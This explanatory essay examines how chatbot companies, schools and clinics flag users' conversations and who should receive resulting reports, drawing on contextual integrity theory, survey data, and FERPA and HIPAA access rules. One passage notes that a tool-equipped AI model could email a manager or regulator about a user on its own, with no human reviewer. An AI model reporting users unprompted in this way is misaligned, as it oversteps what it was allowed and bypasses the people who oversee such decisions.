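# Who should receive an AI system's reports about the people it talks with

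## What happens between a user's message and a report to someone else

People use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for homework and office work, and many also write to them about their health, their marriages or their anger at someone. The companies that run these services keep the text and use software to scan it for signs of danger or broken rules. When the software finds such a sign, it automatically marks the conversation with a flag. Some flags lead to a report, meaning any message about the user's conduct that reaches another person. Depending on the service, that person may work for the company, or may be a parent, a school counsellor, a manager or a police officer.

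Most American adults now use these systems. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that 65% of US adults had used a large language model, the kind of software behind a chatbot, in the week before their May 2026 survey, up from 52% in early 2025. The most common use is searching for information, at 42% of adults, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), which draws on 5,119 interviews from February, reports that one adult in ten says they use chatbots for emotional support. That share comes to more than 25 million Americans. Among adults under 30 it is one in five, according to a chart in Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), and Silberling (2026), in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*,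 reported 12% for teenagers. Estimates of how many people confide in chatbots depend a good deal on how the question is worded. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) uses a broader category and reports that 27% of adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social exchanges with chatbots.

*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases that show why it is hard to decide who should hear about such conversations, since silence can lead to deaths and reporting can lead to criminal charges over words typed to a machine. In June 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, suspended an account over conversations about gun violence without telling the police, and in February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. In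 the second case, as Wilkins (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, a Florida woman who was reported faces a second-degree felony charge over violent ideas she had typed to Claude.

### From message to report

Suppose a tenant writes to a consumer chatbot that he could kill his landlord. At this point only the model has read the message, and the message is used only to produce an answer. Cheon and colleagues use this moment as the baseline for judging every later step. They apply contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that information should flow by the norms of the setting in which a person shared it. They acknowledge that the baseline is their own normative choice, because no settled norms for conversations with AI exist yet. The tenant is the sender, and the information is partly about him. It is also about the landlord, who does not know the conversation exists.

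The company then stores the text, which means more people could read it. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked internal documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that those chats can include sensitive personal information. Someone doing that work could in principle come across the tenant's sentence even if it had never been flagged. They would be reading it to improve the product, not to find out whether the landlord is in danger.

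Detection comes next. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists the company's tools: classifiers, which sort text into categories; reasoning models; blocklists; and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. No person has read anything yet, but the conversation is now flagged, and the purpose has changed from answering the tenant to assessing him. The company also acts on complaints from other users, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026).

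If the flag goes further, it goes to a human reviewer, who reads the conversation and decides whether a report should follow. OpenAI has its reviewers look at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant patterns of behaviour over time, because a classifier can detect a signal but miss what the user meant. The tenant's one sentence may therefore lead a stranger to read weeks of his writing, most of it about other things. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, act against the account or pass the case up for a deeper investigation, in which staff rate the overall risk using structured criteria. Reviewers can escalate harmless conversations or dismiss dangerous ones, and there may also be too few of them. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, OpenAI's small team of readers has millions of messages to get through and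 falls behind on the disturbing ones.

Cheon and colleagues read 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, and found that only OpenAI stated that humans decide whether to contact law enforcement. Google, Meta and xAI say that people may view conversations, but don't connect this to any report. Anthropic and Microsoft describe a degree of belief, such as "good faith", but don't say who must hold it. The companies may well be more careful in practice than their documents indicate, but an outsider cannot tell.

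Most cases end without an outside report. OpenAI handles the majority of its enforcement, including bans for violence, directly with the user. When a report does go out, its content depends heavily on the recipient. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's cannot open the conversations, and OpenAI promises them only the information they need to support the teenager's safety. A report to the police can contain all or part of the conversation and account information, according to Cheon and colleagues' table of the stages. The amount of text therefore grows at review, and what is then sent outside may be a short warning or nearly all of that text.

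The recipient may act on the report or send it on. In another Florida case, OpenAI reported a man to the FBI, and federal agents gave the county sheriff's office two months of his messages to ChatGPT without the chatbot's replies, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which draws on USA Today's coverage. A deputy working from such a file has to guess what the man was responding to. The man's employer dismissed him after learning of the charges, according to 爱范儿's *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (2026). OpenAI had chosen one recipient, but within weeks the consequences had spread beyond the FBI, and the purpose had shifted from protecting a possible victim to punishing the man.

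### Who controls the flag

The tenant was using a consumer chatbot run by its maker. With such a chatbot, the maker writes the rules, runs the detection software, employs or hires the reviewers, and picks the recipient. The user's only contract is with that company, and he can learn only what it publishes about its criteria.

When a school or an employer buys a chatbot for its own people, it becomes the customer, and its administrators manage the accounts. Depending on the product and the contract, they may be able to search the logs or choose which topics raise a flag, so someone with power over the user's grades or salary can see a flag before any specialist has looked at it. The chatbot's maker may also keep running its own detection. In that case, an employee who wants to know who reads her chats has to check two sets of rules, and she may not have access to either.

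Schools can install monitoring software that scans what students write to other companies' chatbots and alerts school staff. *Monitoring Students' AI Chats Is a Booming Business* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that teachers and administrators across the United States are increasingly turning to such products from GoGuardian and other companies. One seller warned educators that the risks of students using AI "can literally be deadly". The warning may be sincere, but it is also a sales pitch, and a company that sells monitoring has little commercial reason to set a high threshold for alerts. The chatbot's maker need not know about the school's software and may flag the same message under its own rules, so one message can lead to separate alerts to a parent and an assistant principal.

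The remaining arrangement removes most of the chain because the model sends the report itself. Some models can use tools such as email, and could in principle write to a manager or a regulator. One system would then detect the problem, judge it and send the report, with no reviewer unless someone had built in an approval step. Whoever gave the model its tools and instructions controls whether it can do this, and may never have thought about reports. A model in an ordinary chat window can't send reports this way. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two police reports, six weeks apart, both of which the company decided to make. Users who want to know whether they will be reported would therefore have to ask the company rather than the chatbot.

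### Reports a company starts and disclosures the state demands

A user's messages can reach someone else in three ways that are easy to confuse. An alert is a report meant to bring care or supervision, and it goes to a parent, a school, an employer or a contact whom an adult user has chosen. A referral is a report that a company sends to the police or another state authority without being asked. Compelled disclosure starts with investigators who already suspect someone. They obtain a subpoena or a warrant, and the company hands over what the order covers.

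An investigator has to persuade a judge to get a warrant, but Cheon and colleagues point out that before a referral, the company itself forms the suspicion, finding the conversation by its own criteria and deciding alone whether it is serious enough. They use the Stored Communications Act, the US law on when service providers may hand over customers' messages, as a benchmark, but leave open whether it applies directly to chatbots. The Act permits but does not require a provider to volunteer information in an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury.

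In an emergency, the police can ask a company for user data without a court order, and the company may provide it. Under its policy on government requests for user data, OpenAI (2026) discloses data only in response to valid legal process or when it believes in good faith that there is an emergency. From July to December 2025, it received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one. It also received 75 requests for content, meaning what users wrote or received, and disclosed data in 62 cases. For other account data, it received 224 requests and disclosed data in 146 cases.

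Government requests have risen quickly since then. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 620 non-content requests, 146 content requests and 28 emergency requests for January to June 2026, so each category roughly doubled or tripled in half a year. The referrals OpenAI makes to law enforcement on its own initiative are now on a similar scale. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reported more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, which exceeds the number of government requests for the content of conversations in the previous six months. That is still very few compared with the millions of people who confide in chatbots. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report, on violence prevention, in early 2027.

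US law requires online services that learn of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a clearinghouse that reviews the reports and sends them to law enforcement. The company starts the report, but the law specifies who receives it. OpenAI filed 126,597 of these reports in the first half of 2026. OpenAI explains that several reports may concern the same user or piece of content, so the figure is not a count of offenders.

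Users are more likely to be told when a government requests their data than when a company reports them to the police on its own initiative. Five of the six companies that Cheon and colleagues examined have a principle of notifying users of government requests. None stated that it notifies users after making its own report to the police.

### What each recipient can do with a report

The consequences of the sentence about the landlord depend heavily on who receives it. The table lists the usual recipients and their powers over the user.

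| Recipient | How the report usually arrives | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own staff | A flag inside the service | Warn the user, restrict or ban the account, send a report onward |
| Parent | An alert by email, text message or phone notification | Comfort, ask questions, supervise, change the account's settings |
| Contact whom an adult has chosen | An alert under an arrangement the user made in advance | Call, visit, comfort; no formal power |
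| School | An alert from monitoring software or from the school's own chatbot | Offer counselling, call the parents, discipline |
| Employer | An alert or log from a workplace chatbot, or news of an arrest | Offer support, discipline, dismiss |
| NCMEC | A report that the law requires | Review it and send it to law enforcement |
| Police | A referral, or disclosure under a court order | Check on a possible victim, investigate, arrest |
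| Prosecutors and courts | A file from the police | Charge, convict, sentence |

Mistakes are much easier to undo near the top of the table than at the bottom. OpenAI says that users it has banned can appeal, and that it reverses the ban if the appeal succeeds. A parent who gets a needless alert has an awkward conversation with their teenager. OpenAI explicitly accepts that risk in *Introducing parental controls* (2025), arguing that it is better to alert a parent when there may be no real danger than to stay silent. The argument is much weaker for an employer, who may be unable to help but can fire the user, and weaker still for the police, because an arrest stays on record.

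The rows also overlap, because one recipient can pass a report to another. A frightened parent can call the police, and a principal can call both the parent and the police. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was working out when to contact emergency services if it detected an imminent threat to a teenager's life and could not reach a parent. Whoever chooses the first recipient also affects who else is likely to find out, but has much less control over that.

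## Judging whether a recipient fits the setting in which the words were written

Whether a recipient should get a report depends on more than what the recipient can do with it. Most people would expect a school counsellor and a police officer to learn different things about a student, even if the two had offices on the same corridor. Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains where such expectations come from and when they deserve respect.

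Older accounts of privacy protected sensitive facts and private places, so they offered little guidance on a camera on a public street. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) proposed judging such surveillance by the norms of the setting in which it gathers and spreads information. In her book *Privacy in Context* (2010), she argues that the right to privacy is a right to an appropriate flow of personal information, not a right to control it or restrict access to it. As Bit by Bit's *Privacy* illustrates, many patients would not mind their doctor sharing their medical record with another doctor, but would object if the doctor sold it to a marketing company.

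### The elements of a flow and the norms that govern it

Every flow has five elements. The sender passes the information on, and the recipient gets it. The subject is the person it is about, who may be someone else, like the landlord in the tenant's message. The type of information might be a grade, a diagnosis or a threat. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information moves. Nissenbaum's (2007) essay, also called *Privacy in Context*, gives examples including confidentiality, consent, compulsion (as in testimony under oath) and desert, where someone deserves to know. She doubts that a complete list is possible.

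A norm fixes values for all five elements, so changing any one of them creates a new flow that needs its own justification. Norms belong to settings such as health care, education or friendship, each with its own roles and purposes. One building can contain more than one setting. Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024), in *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research*, point out that a teacher experiences a school as a workplace. Similarly, a police officer who works in a school still has the role of a police officer.

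A setting's purposes explain why its norms deserve to survive. Doctors keep confidences partly because a patient with a stigmatised disease might otherwise stay away, and might then infect others. In Nissenbaum's other example, citizens vote in secret so that nobody can pressure them, while their representatives vote openly so that the public can hold them to account. The two kinds of vote involve much the same type of information, but their purposes call for opposite rules.

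For a new practice, Nissenbaum's book sets out a heuristic of nine steps, which Kumar and colleagues explain one by one:

1. Describe the practice as a flow of information.
2. Identify the types of information, the activities and the purposes, and link them to a setting.
3. Identify the subjects, senders and recipients.
4. Identify the transmission principles.
5. Find the settled norms of that setting and note where the practice departs from them.
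6. Make a first judgement on whether the practice violates them.
7. Consider the effects on freedom, power, fairness and other moral and political values.
8. Weigh those effects against the purposes of the setting.
9. Recommend keeping, changing or rejecting the practice.

A departure from the norms at step 6 is therefore a reason for suspicion, and steps 7 and 8 can still rescue the practice.

### One message and four possible recipients

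A 16-year-old writes to her school's chatbot that she has been cutting herself and that her father hits her. She is the sender and the chatbot is the recipient. The message has two subjects, the student and her father, and contains two types of information, her self-harm and an accusation of violence. She presumably wrote it to get an answer. The school owns the account, which suggests an educational setting, but what she wrote is closer to what people tell a counsellor.

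The table fills in the elements for a report to each of four recipients. The subjects are the student and her father throughout.

| Recipient and role | Sender | Type of information | Transmission principle | Element that decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Father: carer, and the person accused | School's alert software | Self-harm, perhaps the accusation | A parent's responsibility for a child | Recipient: fails |
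| School counsellor: looks after students' welfare | School's alert software | Self-harm and the accusation | Need, with confidentiality except in danger | All five fit |
| Police officer at the school: enforces the law | School staff or alert software | Self-harm and a possible crime | Emergency, or report of a crime | Type: self-harm fails, the accusation may fit |
| Software vendor: runs the chatbot | The student, through the school's account | Full conversation and account details | Processing on the school's behalf | Transmission principle: fits only within that limit |

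If the student had written only about self-harm, there would have been good reason to send a report to her father, since parents are responsible for their children's safety. Her accusation makes him a subject of the report as well as its recipient, and he can punish her for it. Removing the accusation from the alert does not solve this, because he may ask what else she wrote, perhaps that same night. Her mother might be a suitable recipient, but an automatic alert goes to whatever address the school has on file.

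How students feel about their grades is a poor basis for inferring a norm in this case. PrivaCI (2026), the report of an annual symposium on contextual integrity, describes Chanenson and Chetty's interviews with 19 American high-school students. The students were generally most comfortable with parents seeing educational data, often more than with teachers or administrators. About half were uneasy about monitoring software such as device tracking. Their comfort depended on the purpose, and some of it may have been resignation, because students cannot refuse most of the software their schools use.

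The counsellor is a fitting recipient because hearing this kind of thing is a counsellor's job. The student should know before she writes that confidentiality is limited, because American school staff must generally report suspected child abuse to the authorities. A counsellor who doesn't read an overnight alert until eight in the morning learns of the danger too late. Contextual integrity does not cover how quickly a recipient sees a report, so a school that relies on it also needs someone in a similar role on call at night.

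The two types of information differ in whether they should go to the police officer. Self-harm is a health matter, and reporting it to the officer could lead to questioning but no care. The accusation describes a possible crime against the student, so police involvement may serve her, though probably after the counsellor has spoken to her. Forwarding the whole conversation would give the officer both. If she wrote that her father was attacking her at that moment, the principle for sharing the information would be that of an emergency, and the report should go to whichever emergency service could reach her, since the school's officer has gone home.

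Because the vendor already has the text, whether a further use fits the setting depends on the condition under which the text was shared. An employee who reads the conversation to check a flag for the school acts within the vendor's role. If the same employee uses it to improve a product for other customers, that use doesn't fit the setting, even though the recipient and the information are the same.

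The flag is a further type of information because it is an inference about the student. In another study that PrivaCI describes, Shore Ingber and Andalibi surveyed 598 people about AI inferences and predictions. Participants found it more appropriate to pass on AI outputs about someone's present than about their distant future. An alert that the student wrote tonight about cutting herself is easier to defend than a score for her risk over the coming year.

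Alerting the father gives more power to the person the student fears and undermines the purpose of offering her help. Based on steps 7 to 9, the report should go to the counsellor or a colleague on call, who passes the accusation on as the law requires and decides with the student what to tell her mother.

### Norms as logic that software can check

A school or vendor that wants software to follow these rules has to state them precisely. *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, puts parts of her theory into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about past and future events. The paper contrasts this approach with role-based access, which gives each person the information their job requires. Its norms also cover whom the information is about, how it travels, and what people did before or must do afterwards.

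The norms come in two kinds. Positive norms permit a flow if a condition holds. Negative norms forbid it unless a condition holds. According to Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, a flow is acceptable if it satisfies at least one positive norm and every negative norm that applies. In simplified notation:

send(p, q, m) and contains(m, s, t) → (P₁ or P₂ or …) and (N₁ and N₂ and …)

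Here p sends message m to q, and m contains information of type t about subject s. The Ps are positive norms and the Ns are negative ones. For the 16-year-old, P₁ might permit the alert system to send safety information about a student to a counsellor, and P₂ might permit the same for a parent. N₁ might forbid sending a report to anyone whom the student accuses of violence in that conversation. The alert to her father satisfies P₂ but breaks N₁ because she accused him, so the software blocks it. The software also blocks a self-harm alert to the police officer, because no positive norm covers it.

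Rules on passing information further need temporal operators such as "previously" and "eventually", which *The Economist*'s "The Logic of Privacy" (2007) compares to plus and minus in arithmetic. With these operators, a confidentiality rule can state that a counsellor who previously received information in confidence may not send it to anyone else unless an exception applies. An exception can carry a duty of its own. Datta and colleagues cite a HIPAA provision that permits disclosures in reports of abuse or domestic violence only if the provider informs the victim. If the duty is only to act "eventually", nobody can prove it was broken, because the sender might still fulfil it later. A school that promises to tell students about reports should therefore say within how many hours it will do so.

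Software can check a role or a time stamp, but it can't reliably determine from a log whether a reviewer honestly believed that a student was in danger. Datta and colleagues wrote an algorithm that checks as much of a policy as the log allows and leaves the rest for human auditors. They tested it on simulated logs against the entire HIPAA Privacy Rule. Expressing norms in logic shows a designer which parts of a reporting policy a machine can enforce and which depend on people. Datta (2018) noted in *Understanding Privacy and Contextual Integrity* that Microsoft used a related system to check how its search engine Bing handled data, but that the policies it enforced were "quite far" from the norms of the theory.

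### What ChatGPT users find acceptable

The worked example relies on judgements about what people expect, and surveys can test some of them. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 US adults who used ChatGPT. Each read 30 short scenarios in which someone had received their ChatGPT conversations. The scenarios varied randomly in seven details: the recipient, the recipient's location, the purpose, which conversations the recipient got, whether the user had agreed or known, whether the conversations were anonymous, and whether they still contained identifying details. Participants rated on a 100-point scale how appropriate each use was and how much it would concern them, giving 9,000 judgements on each question.

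They disliked nearly all of it, rating appropriateness at 37.6 on average, where 50 is neutral, and concern at 67.3. The table gives the estimated effect of changing one detail.

| Change in the scenario | Effect on appropriateness, in points |
|---|---|
| User did not know of the collection, instead of being asked beforehand | −4.15 |
| User knew of it, instead of being asked beforehand | −0.37, not significant |
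| Identifying details left in | −2.03 |
| Conversations not anonymous | −1.36 |
| Another recipient in place of a hospital | −0.23 to +1.28, none significant |

Tran and colleagues conclude that users care more about procedural safeguards than about how trustworthy the recipient is. However, the safeguards had small effects. Even with all of them in place and a hospital as the recipient, the estimate was 41.4, still on the disapproving side of neutral. The researchers stress the value of asking for consent, but their estimates show hardly any difference between asking users and merely informing them. Approval dropped when users were not told about the sharing.

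Two of the three safeguards are also of little use for these reports. A counsellor can't help an anonymous student, so an alert has to identify her. Only the finding about secrecy applies here, and it counts against companies that report users to the police without ever telling them.

Recipients may still matter. The scenarios offered a hospital, a big technology company, a government agency, an insurer, a charitable foundation and two kinds of university researcher. These are strangers to most participants, and none was a parent, a school, an employer or specifically the police. Also, no scenario described anyone as being in danger. Tran and colleagues suggest that their scenarios may have left out the distinctions users care about.

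Interviews suggest that people distinguish between recipients when they picture them. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) spoke with 12 disabled adults about what they tell AI assistants. Participants disclosed more or less to AI than to people depending on whether they pictured an assistant that does not judge them or the company that keeps the data. The paper also cites a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, in which 60% of respondents preferred an AI reader to a human for sensitive documents if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents preferred the AI reader if a technology company would receive the images.

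### When norms are unsettled or bad

If one person can hold opposite norms for the same message, different groups are unlikely to agree. Many parents would probably agree with OpenAI that a needless alert is better than a missed danger, but a teenager who writes to a chatbot at night instead of waking her parents has made a different choice. Participants at the PrivaCI symposium noted that when people are still negotiating norms, as in educational technology, it is hard to tell whether the theory describes or prescribes them.

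This uncertainty may favour the parties with the most lawyers. Diamantis argues in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* that if courts adopted the theory, its complexity would help companies, which appear in such cases repeatedly and can afford to argue about context. He cites an objection by the sociologist James Rule that conscientious analysts could reach different conclusions from the same facts. At the symposium, Apthorpe also raised the worry of "context gaming", in which an organisation shapes users' expectations so that a questionable flow looks normal. For example, an AI company could announce that it reports some users to the police, wait until the practice is widely known, and then cite that familiarity as evidence of a norm.

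Old norms can also be bad. For a long time many people held that what happens in a family should stay there, and that norm would protect the father in the example. Nissenbaum partly accepts that her theory has a conservative bias. She argues that a broken norm is a warning, and that someone still has to ask whether the norm serves the purposes of its setting. A norm of family secrecy that hides violence defeats the family's purpose of caring for children, so step 8 counts against it. This answers the charge of conservatism better than it answers Rule's objection, because people can disagree about purposes too. Tschantz and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems*, acknowledge that researchers need to study further how settings form and what determines their purposes.

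One way to deal with the lack of settled norms is to borrow norms from a familiar setting. Diamantis recounts that scholars did this for search engines by comparing them with public libraries. Chatbots have three natural comparisons, but each is flawed in some way.

What people write to an AI often resembles what they would tell a counsellor, and counselling has a developed rule that professionals keep confidences except where there is a serious danger. But Cheon and colleagues point out that a conversation with an AI involves no professional with a duty of confidentiality, and that software usually screens it first. A therapist can also ask a patient what he meant before breaking his confidence, whereas a company's reviewer has only a stranger's transcript.

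Diaries come closer to how some people feel about their chats. Taheri and colleagues cite earlier research in which disabled users treated chatbots "kind of like a diary". Unlike a diary, a chatbot replies, and its questions can draw out more than the user had planned to say. The chats are also stored on a company's servers. If the norm is that nobody reads a diary without permission, applying it to chats would rule out even a report that could save the user's life.

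Comparing chats to private mail correctly treats the company as a provider that carries and stores the words. The comparison is also close to users' own view, since participants in Tran and colleagues' study ranked chats as more sensitive than email and less sensitive than texts or phone calls. But a chat has no person at the other end. If the tenant had emailed his threat to a friend, the friend could have warned the landlord. The case for a report is stronger with a chatbot because perhaps only the company can notice the threat. It is also weaker because the tenant hasn't threatened anyone directly and may only have been venting.

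A decision-maker can start from a presumption of confidentiality instead of choosing one comparison. Cheon and colleagues use this presumption as their baseline. They expect the company to justify any use of a conversation beyond answering the user, because the company changes the flow of information and knows how its detection works. They accept detection and review to prevent abuse if the company discloses their scope and standards. For referrals, they derive eight criteria from counselling and private communications. They do not apply the presumption to alerts, which mainly lead to care. That exclusion looks too generous in the case of the 16-year-old, since an alert to her father could hurt her more than a referral would.

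A presumption against reporting only settles who has to make the case when the arguments are unclear. It doesn't settle how much danger justifies a report, and failing to report can also harm people. Counselling offers the best model for the exceptions, provided that companies use trained reviewers and published rules to make up for the absence of a professional counsellor.

### Why consent and control are not enough

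A simpler approach would be to let users decide who receives reports about them. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, quotes two rival definitions of privacy. The legal scholar Charles Fried defines it as "the control we have over information about ourselves", and Ruth Gavison defines it as a limit on other people's access to an individual. On Gavison's definition, reports to the counsellor and the police officer both reduce the student's privacy, and it is hard to say why one is worse. On Fried's, we can settle the question by asking the student.

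Letting users control who receives reports works well when an adult names a friend in advance for the chatbot's maker to alert in a crisis. The user knows the friend and the purpose, and can change his mind. It works much less well when the user only agrees to a clause in the terms of service. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, says the flaw is assuming that people can understand every relevant fact when they agree. Someone who signs up for help with spreadsheets can't foresee what he will write during a divorce. Benthall, in *Adaptively Regulating Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, calls the burden on individuals impossible. Control also belongs only to the account holder, so if a user talks about killing his landlord, the landlord has no say over who receives the conversation.

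Defenders of control could cite Tran and colleagues, who found that users cared whether they had known about the sharing and seemed indifferent to who received their words. Contextual integrity can accommodate this by treating consent and notice as transmission principles. That reply is fair, but contextual integrity could have explained either result, so this one gives it little support. The two accounts differ more clearly in the worked example. A 16-year-old using a school account had little choice about the software, and schools commonly ask parents to consent on a child's behalf, so her father could be the person who agrees to receive the alerts.

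## Access by role in school and health privacy law

Contextual integrity gives a school a reason not to alert the 16-year-old's father, but the school may still have to show him the conversation if he asks. Two US laws set most of the rules on who may see records about students and patients. FERPA, from 1974, protects education records. HIPAA, from 1996, protects health information held by care providers, health plans and their contractors. Both grant access according to a person's role. Their access rules don't mention AI, so schools and clinics have to apply the laws' general definitions to chat logs and flags.

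### When the laws reach a chatbot

FERPA covers schools and universities that receive funding from the US Department of Education, including nearly every public school. The regulations, reproduced on the department's *FERPA* page, define an education record as recorded information, in any medium, that relates directly to a student and that the school or someone acting for it maintains. When a school buys a chatbot for its students, the company usually stores the chats on the school's behalf, so both a log tied to a student's account and a flag on that log fit the definition.

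HIPAA's protection also depends on who holds the information. The law binds health plans, clearinghouses that process health data, most care providers, and the "business associates" that handle health information for them, according to *The HIPAA Privacy Rule and Parental Access to Minor Children’s Medical Records* (2025), a letter from the US Department of Health and Human Services. HIPAA therefore protects a description of chest pain typed into a clinic's chatbot, but usually not the same description typed into the chatbot maker's own website.

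| Where the words are | Law that usually applies | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A person's own account with a consumer chatbot | Neither | The company acts for no school or clinic |
| A chatbot that a school supplies | FERPA | The company keeps the log for the school |
| A chatbot that a clinic or health plan supplies | HIPAA | The company is a contractor of the clinic or plan |
| A school counsellor's or school nurse's file | FERPA | HIPAA leaves out education records |
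| A college clinic's treatment record of a student | Neither, while only those treating the student see it | Both laws leave out such records |
| A chatbot that an employer supplies | Usually neither | The employer is acting as neither a school nor a care provider |

The rules on who may see a text can change when someone copies it. If a consumer chatbot company alerts a school about a student, the alert becomes an education record under FERPA once the school keeps it, but the law doesn't cover the company's own copy. A patient who pastes test results into a consumer chatbot gives its maker a copy that HIPAA doesn't cover. Patients may soon do this more often. *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps* (Hughes, 2026) reports on a new federal rule that will get records to patients faster, and *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* (Gayed, 2026) adds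 that access through apps will be free.

The hardest case is when a teacher tells a class to use a free chatbot and the school has no contract with the company. FERPA lets a school treat an outside company as a school official only if the school directly controls how the company uses and keeps student records. A free account gives the school hardly any such control.

### Who may see a student's record

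Before a school discloses information that identifies a student, it normally needs a parent's signed consent, which must specify the records, the purpose and the recipient. The most important exception for alerts covers school officials, including teachers, whom the school has determined to have a "legitimate educational interest" in the record. The school sets its own criteria for who is an official and what counts as a legitimate interest, and publishes them in a yearly notice. It must also use reasonable methods to limit officials to the records in which they have such an interest. A school without technical access controls can rely on a written policy if the policy is effective, which will be hard to show if all staff can open every alert.

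A contractor can count as a school official if it does work the school would otherwise use employees to do, is under the school's direct control as described above, and obeys the limits on passing records on. The Department of Education added contractors to the rule in 2008, and also required schools to limit officials to records in which they have an interest (Federal Register, 2008). A vendor's reviewer who checks a flag for a school can meet these conditions, since the school would otherwise need its own staff to read the chat.

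Parents have much stronger rights than officials. Either parent may inspect a child's education records, and the school must comply within 45 days. It can refuse only if it has evidence of a court order, state statute or legally binding document that specifically revokes the parent's rights. The regulations contain no general exception for suspected abuse. Even if the 16-year-old's school sends its alert only to the counsellor, her father can ask to read the log a week later. He can also claim that the accusation against him is inaccurate and ask the school to amend it, and he is entitled to a hearing if it declines. Removing this right would hurt other students, because their families can use it to correct false flags in their records.

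The school has a few ways to limit what the father can see. A counsellor's private notes fall outside FERPA if she uses them only as a memory aid and shows them to nobody except a temporary substitute. The chat log can't qualify, because the vendor holds it. The school could also keep logs for only a short time, though it can't destroy a record while a request to inspect it is outstanding. Where staff suspect abuse, they should ask the school's lawyer about state law and a court order before the father makes a request, since the 45 days FERPA gives the school to respond may be too short if they start only then.

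These rights pass to the student at 18, or earlier if the student enters college. The school may still disclose records to the student's parents, even without an emergency, if the student is their dependent for tax purposes. A 20-year-old who confides in a university's chatbot may not realise that her tax status affects whether the university can share the log with her parents.

FERPA does not cover records that a school's law enforcement unit creates for a law enforcement purpose and maintains. It neither requires nor forbids the school to disclose them. An education record that a counsellor gives to the unit stays protected, as does the identifying information in it. Schools therefore have reason to be careful about who first receives an alert. If the unit ran the alert software, someone could argue that the alerts were law enforcement records from the start, which would leave parents and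 students without FERPA rights over them.

Anyone who receives a record under the officials or emergency exceptions may use it only for the purpose the school disclosed it for, and generally needs consent to pass it on. These limits don't apply to parents or to people who receive records under a court order or subpoena. The school may also send records to a school where the student seeks to enrol, and may tell staff there about past discipline for dangerous conduct if they have a legitimate interest in the student's behaviour. A student's next school can therefore learn about an alert that led to a suspension.

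### Who may see a patient's record

HIPAA requires more planning than FERPA. Its minimum necessary standard limits a disclosure to the information needed for its purpose, an idea that HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement* traces to older codes of confidentiality. The federal regulation *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* (eCFR) requires a clinic to identify the staff members or classes of staff who need health information, the categories each needs, and any conditions on their access. If the clinic uses a chatbot, the receptionist might see only that a patient needs an urgent appointment, while the nurse on call also sees the reason.

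The clinic needs a standing protocol that limits what it sends in routine disclosures. For other disclosures, it must develop criteria and review each request individually. It may not use or disclose an entire medical record unless it can specifically justify needing all of it. A clinic that attaches the whole chat to every alert because the software makes this easy would probably fail that test. The standard is weaker when public officials ask for information, because the clinic may accept their assurance that they are requesting the minimum necessary if relying on it is reasonable.

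UNC School of Government's *Minimum necessary* (2013) lists disclosures to a care provider for treatment among the exceptions to the minimum necessary rule, along with disclosures to the patient, those the patient has authorised and those the law requires. A clinic may therefore send a specialist everything when the purpose is treatment. The treatment exception doesn't cover use by the clinic's own staff, so the clinic still has to decide which of them can open the chats.

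Psychotherapy notes have extra protection, and most uses by anyone but their author require the patient's written authorisation. These are notes that a mental health professional writes about a counselling session and keeps apart from the rest of the file. A chatbot transcript probably doesn't qualify, because no professional wrote it and the clinic may well store it in the main record. A therapist's notes on a conversation could therefore have more protection than the patient's own messages to the clinic's chatbot about the same problem.

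HIPAA's default rule for parents is similar to FERPA's. A parent is usually the child's "personal representative" and can exercise the child's rights, including access to the record. The 2025 letter from HHS lists three exceptions: the child may lawfully consent to the care alone, the care is at a court's direction, or the parent has agreed to confidentiality between the child and the provider. A provider may also refuse to treat a parent as the representative if the provider reasonably believes that the child has been or may be abused, or that giving the parent this status could endanger the child. If the 16-year-old had written to a clinic's chatbot, the clinic could have withheld the conversation from her father.

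The provider has to make that judgement for the individual patient, so a clinic can't simply block all parents from teenagers' chats. The letter makes parental access an enforcement priority and tells clinics to correct patient-portal defaults that wrongly shut parents out. UNC School of Government's *Unpacking HHS’s Announcement on Parental Consent, HIPAA, and Access to Medical Records* points out that the letter changed no law, but it shows how the agency intends to enforce the existing rules. The letter doesn't discuss AI, but its advice on settings matters for chatbots. A portal that automatically shows new chats to parents could display the accusation to the father before any clinician has read it. The clinic could briefly hold flagged chats for a clinician to read. The deadline for answering a records request, which Gayed gives as 30 days now and 15 under the new rule, leaves time for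 this.

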